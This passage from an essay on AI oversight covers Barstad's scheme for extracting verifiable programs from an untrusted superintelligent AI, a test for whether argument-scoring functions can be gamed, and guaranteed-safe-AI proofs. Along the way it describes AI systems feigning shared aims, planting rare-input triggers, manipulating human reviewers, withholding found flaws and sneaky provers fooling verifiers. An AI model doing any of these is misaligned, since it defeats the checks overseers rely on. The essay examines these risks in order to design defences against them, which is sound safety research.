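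Review time is still worth scoring, because the company that He and colleagues studied ran short of it. But a designer can first set a maximum false acceptance rate, then prefer the system that is quickest to review among those that meet it. The pharmacy in the first example allowed its staff to miss at most a quarter of wrong doses. Neither version of Magentic-UI would meet that standard, since people missed 46% of the errors with each.

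Measuring false acceptance requires outputs with known faults. For code, the best are changes that pass the tests but don't work, like some of those METR's maintainers rejected, because only a reviewer can catch these errors. The training reward will still have to be a proxy, such as edit size or resemblance to human work, but a developer can discard that proxy if real reviewers miss more faults in the trained model's code than before.

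Code needs one more measure, because a reviewer may correctly judge that a program works and still be unable to change it a year later. The direct test is to give the code to another programmer, ask for a new feature, and record how long it takes and what breaks. One controlled experiment of this kind, cited by He and colleagues, did not find that code people had written with AI was harder to change. It is weaker evidence about code that an agent wrote alone and nobody read.

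## A proposal to make an untrusted AI compete on verifiability

In the cases so far, developers could compare at least some of a model's work with the truth. Tor Økland Barstad considers a harder case, in which an AI is superintelligent (far more capable than people in most fields) and may be pretending to share its developers' aims. In *Some comments regarding first uses of AGI outside of the digital realm*, part of a series on LessWrong, he suggests that people ask such a system for narrow programs instead of answers, and favour the programs they can verify most thoroughly. He offers this as a contingency plan in case a superintelligent AI arrives before anyone knows how to make one trustworthy, and as an extra safeguard if somebody does know.

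The plan depends on some kinds of answers being harder to fake than others. The first post in the series, *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, gives the example of asking an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to prove a mathematical conjecture. A business plan can look excellent and still serve somebody else's purposes, but a false proof that passes for a real one is much harder to produce.

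### Programs instead of answers

Barstad calls the programs he wants "specialized transparent verifiable programs". A specialised program handles a limited range of tasks, perhaps one kind of question in one format. A transparent program is as easy for people to understand as possible, and comes with diagrams and plain descriptions of the code. Any neural network it needs can influence only a small part of the program. A program is verifiable if people can establish how it behaves through formal proofs, tests of its parts, or comparisons with data that the AI never saw. All three properties are matters of degree.

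Barstad gives the example of someone who wants a good chess move. He would have her ask the AI for a program that searches for good moves, because the AI could tailor a single move and its explanation to the position in front of her. With a program, the AI has to commit to the same code for every position and knows less about how she will use it, so it is harder to mislead her about any one position. She can test the program by playing it against other chess programs and checking whether it wins with less computation. Its code may also be easier to understand than the moves themselves, and easier to prove things about than the code of a more general system.

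Barstad also argues that if a superintelligent AI delivers a confusing program, people have a reason to distrust it, because the AI could have written clear code. This works well for chess, where programmers know roughly how complicated a good program needs to be, but they don't know this for a problem that nobody has solved before. Clear writing doesn't prove honesty either, since the sneaky solutions in the OpenAI experiment on school mathematics could be tidy and still wrong.

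A program could pass every check and misbehave only in rare circumstances. Barstad accepts that people may not be able to rule this out, but he suggests several ways to make such misbehaviour harder. One is to look for special cases that a simpler program wouldn't need. A calculator with separate circuitry for 237 + 418 would be suspicious, because the general method for addition already covers that sum. Another is to search for small rewrites of a program that don't change its output where people can check it, but change it substantially where they can't. If some of these rewrites are no longer than the original program, its good behaviour in the checkable cases is weak evidence of how it behaves in the others.

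He would also have different systems write the same program and compare the results. This helps only if the systems don't share blind spots or aims. Yang and colleagues found that three language models could agree unanimously about mathematical proofs and still fail a human audit, even though those models weren't trying to deceive anyone.

### Giving up efficiency for verifiability

When choosing between designs, Barstad advises minimising "functionality that is hard to verify to a comprehensive degree", even if this makes the program more complicated or slower. Suppose one dose-calculating program has 1,000 lines, 300 of which nobody can verify thoroughly. Another has 4,000 lines and takes five times as long to run, but it consists mostly of modules that people have already tested in other programs, and only 50 lines are hard to verify. Barstad's rule favours the second program, whereas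 a penalty on size, like the one CORELS uses for rule lists, favours the first.

This is arguably a better proxy than size, because a long program made of well-tested parts may need little new checking. But someone has to decide which lines are hard to verify, and Barstad doesn't say how much slowdown is acceptable in exchange for easier verification.

The loss of speed may be avoidable. Barstad suggests having programs rewrite code and prove that the new version always gives the same output as the old one. People could then inspect a slow, readable version and run a fast, unreadable one. Kim and Lee's translator divides the work similarly, but an equivalence proof would guarantee the same output for every input. A false proof would also be easy to refute, since a single input that gave different outputs would discredit it and cast doubt on the system that accepted it.

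### Scoring readability, and checking the score

Barstad separates the search for a good program from the scoring function used to rate programs. Even a perfect search is useless if the score doesn't reflect what people want. To score readability, he would start with an imperfect function, correct it whenever it misses an obvious improvement, and later test it against programs that predict human judgement.

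In practice, a developer might begin by giving programmers pairs of programs that do the same thing, with planted faults, and recording which faults they find. She would use the results to build a predictor of how people will do on new pairs, and test it on programmers whose results it hasn't seen. The predictor could then test the readability score on far more pairs than people have time to read. Suppose the score prefers a 12-line version of a program to a 30-line version, but the predictor expects readers to find 40% of the faults in the short version and 70% in the long one. The developer would check that pair with real readers and, if the predictor was right, change the score to stop rewarding brevity for its own sake. (The figures are invented.)

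Barstad would let the predictor decline to answer when it isn't confident. He thinks an AI could probably help people build predictors that are themselves transparent and verifiable, but finds it plausible that this will fail, because predicting people in general is not a narrow task.

The predictor is also a proxy, so optimising hard against it is risky. Its accuracy matters most on text and code from the untrusted AI, but testing it on that material means showing the material to people, who might be manipulated by it. Barstad says perhaps half of his thinking concerns such problems. He would hide the AI's arguments from people by default and show them only small pieces, which limits the danger but also the testing.

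### Can both sides of a question win?

Some claims, such as the claim that a program matches its description, need an argument as well as a program. Barstad would split such an argument into steps small enough for a person to judge one at a time. A scoring function would combine the predicted judgements with other features, such as the number of assumptions. The AI tries to get a high score whether or not its conclusion is true, so the method depends on the scoring function to favour true conclusions.

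Barstad proposes testing a scoring function by asking for high-scoring arguments on both sides of the same question. If an argument for X and an argument for not-X can both score highly, the function leaves room to mislead, which he calls "wiggle room". People can apply this test without knowing whether X is true. Other AIs would earn points for finding such pairs of arguments.

Suppose a program multiplies a patient's weight in kilograms by 0.5 to get a dose in milligrams, and accepts any weight up to 150 kg. The question is whether it can ever output a dose above 50 mg. It can, because a weight of 150 kg gives 75 mg.

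- The argument that it can't has three steps: the program multiplies weight by 0.5, nobody on the ward weighs over 100 kg, and so no dose exceeds 50 mg. The predicted shares of reviewers who accept these steps are 0.98, 0.93 and 0.97. Few reviewers notice that a nurse could type the wrong weight.
- The argument that it can also has three steps: the program multiplies weight by 0.5, it accepts 150 kg, and 150 kg gives 75 mg. The predicted shares are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99.

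An argument passes if it scores at least 0.9. The table compares three scoring functions.

| Scoring function | "Never above 50 mg" (false) | "Sometimes above 50 mg" (true) | Do both pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted agreement | 0.96 | 0.98 | Yes |
| The same average, but 0 if any step relies on facts outside the code | 0 | 0.98 | No |
| 1 for a reassuring conclusion, 0 for any other | 1 | 0 | No |

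The first function fails the test, and the second is a sensible fix. But the third also passes, even though it always gives the wrong answer here.

A scoring function that gives every argument zero would pass too, so Barstad also measures a function's reach, the range of questions on which some argument can score highly. He expects that leaving less room to mislead will sometimes reduce reach. For example, a function that allows only precisely defined terms may work for mathematics and computer code but not for much else.

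### Objections and replies

A critic in the comments on the series pointed out that a score can refuse to reward contradictory conclusions and still fail to reward truth, as the third function illustrates. Barstad agreed that his test is necessary but not sufficient. The critic also asked why restrictions written by people who don't really understand what they are doing would make high-scoring arguments more trustworthy. A superintelligent AI may know exactly when humans are hard to fool, but people would still have to get it to state those conditions, and they would have to recognise whether its answer was accurate.

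Barstad replies that people can make honest scoring functions easier to write than biased ones. He compares a biased function to a bowl that leaks only on Sunday afternoons, which should be harder to make than a bowl that never leaks. People can limit the length of the code, so that it has no room for a list of favoured conclusions. They can restrict it to a short list of approved questions about each step of the argument, such as whether the terms are clear. They can also hide the subject of the argument from the code, which would rule out the third function in the table because it has to read the conclusion.

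To find out whether people chose the right restrictions, Barstad applies the same test to the restrictions themselves. AIs would look for two scoring functions that both obey the restrictions and show no contradictions of their own, but support opposite conclusions. If the restrictions allow a function that always favours reassuring conclusions, they probably also allow one that always favours alarming conclusions, and the pair would show that the restrictions are too loose. He would also test the functions on conclusions that people can check safely, such as what a piece of code will output. He expects functions to agree more as the restrictions tighten, and would take persistent disagreement as a sign that his assumptions were wrong.

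These replies deal fairly well with deliberate bias towards particular conclusions, but less well with mistakes that nearly all people make in the same direction. If reviewers consistently overlook the same kind of error, a short and general scoring function based on their predicted judgements will favour the same false conclusions every time. A second function based on the same reviewers will probably agree with it, so neither level of the test will reveal a contradiction. Checkable cases may reveal the problem, but people often can't safely check the claims that matter most, such as how an unfamiliar machine will behave once it is built.

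The test also needs AIs that try to find contradictions. If they could find one but don't report it, the scoring function appears sound. Barstad's scheme assumes that at least one AI tries to maximise its points on every request. That is a large assumption to make about untrusted AIs, and his posts don't show how to ensure it holds.

Another commenter objected that checking the output is itself risky. An AI could write code that appears to do one thing but does another, or include something in its output that harms the person reading it. If a program does the checking instead, the AI could exploit a flaw in that program.

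### Verification as a requirement

Barstad is willing to use a program that people are only 90% sure about, if it is part of a larger system where it can help but do little damage. Others argue that verification should be an absolute requirement for powerful AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that powerful AI systems should have to come with a machine-checkable proof that they meet stated safety requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

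This is a gate in the sense used earlier. It isn't always absolute, because the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, and somebody has to choose that limit.

The best argument for a requirement is that testing can't rule out rare failures. *A list of core AI safety problems* explains that an AI can behave well in every situation people have tested and badly in others, and that only an argument covering all situations can exclude this. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, and an untrustworthy AI would need only one as a trigger. A proof can cover them all, and because a simple program can check it, it can come from an AI that nobody trusts.

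A weighted sum protects less well, because a superintelligent AI could perform the task well enough to outweigh a poor verifiability score. Raising the weight on verifiability doesn't solve this unless the designer knows in advance how large the performance gain could be.

The main objection is that people still have to check the specification and the world model. Suppose a program is proven never to recommend more than the maximum dose for a patient's recorded weight. The proof remains valid even if the record is wrong, or if the patient's kidneys are failing and the specification omits kidney function. Mathematicians face a similar problem when they check whether a Lean statement matches what they meant, but they start with a precise question. Nobody has a precise definition of harm to a patient, let alone to a society. *A list of core AI safety problems* itself predicts that countries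 would have to negotiate the objectives for any use of AI large enough to affect them all.

A proof makes checking easier only if the specification and world model are easier to understand than the AI system. They are for a sorting program, but the world model for an AI that gives medical advice would have to describe much of medicine, and people would probably need an AI's help to write it. A readability score like Barstad's would be useful for getting that AI to write as clearly as possible. A designer could require the proof and use the score to choose specifications and world models that people are less likely to misread.

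An absolute requirement also excludes every task for which nobody can write a specification. That may be right for a system that controls a power grid, where an error could be catastrophic, but it would rule out most of what people now use chatbots for.

### What has been tried

Barstad designed his scheme for AIs with superhuman abilities, and nobody appears to have run all of it, though some of its parts exist. AlphaEvolve searches for programs that score well, but people choose the score, which usually measures performance. The small verifier that Kirchner and colleagues trained was a workable stand-in for human judges, at least for school arithmetic.

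Their experiment also comes close to trying out the contradiction test. In each round, the sneaky role's wrong answers eventually scored as high as the correct ones, so by Barstad's standard each verifier left room to mislead, though retraining seemed to reduce that room.

Three parts of the proposal have had no comparable trial: the test one level up, the restrictions meant to make biased scoring functions hard to write, and predictors of human judgement that stay accurate when a much more capable AI is trying to mislead people.

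Guaranteed safe AI has more institutional support. In 2024, the British research agency ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. By 2026, the clearest progress has been in writing proofs. AI systems can now write proofs for difficult mathematics in days or hours. This helps with the verifier but much less with the world model and specification. No developer has published a proof that a leading general-purpose model is safe to use in the world.

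A developer could run the contradiction test before a superintelligent AI exists. She could take a reward model she already uses for essays or research reports, train one model to argue each side of questions with known answers, and count how often both sides pass. She should also count how often only the false side passes, because the test can't detect that failure when nobody knows the answer.
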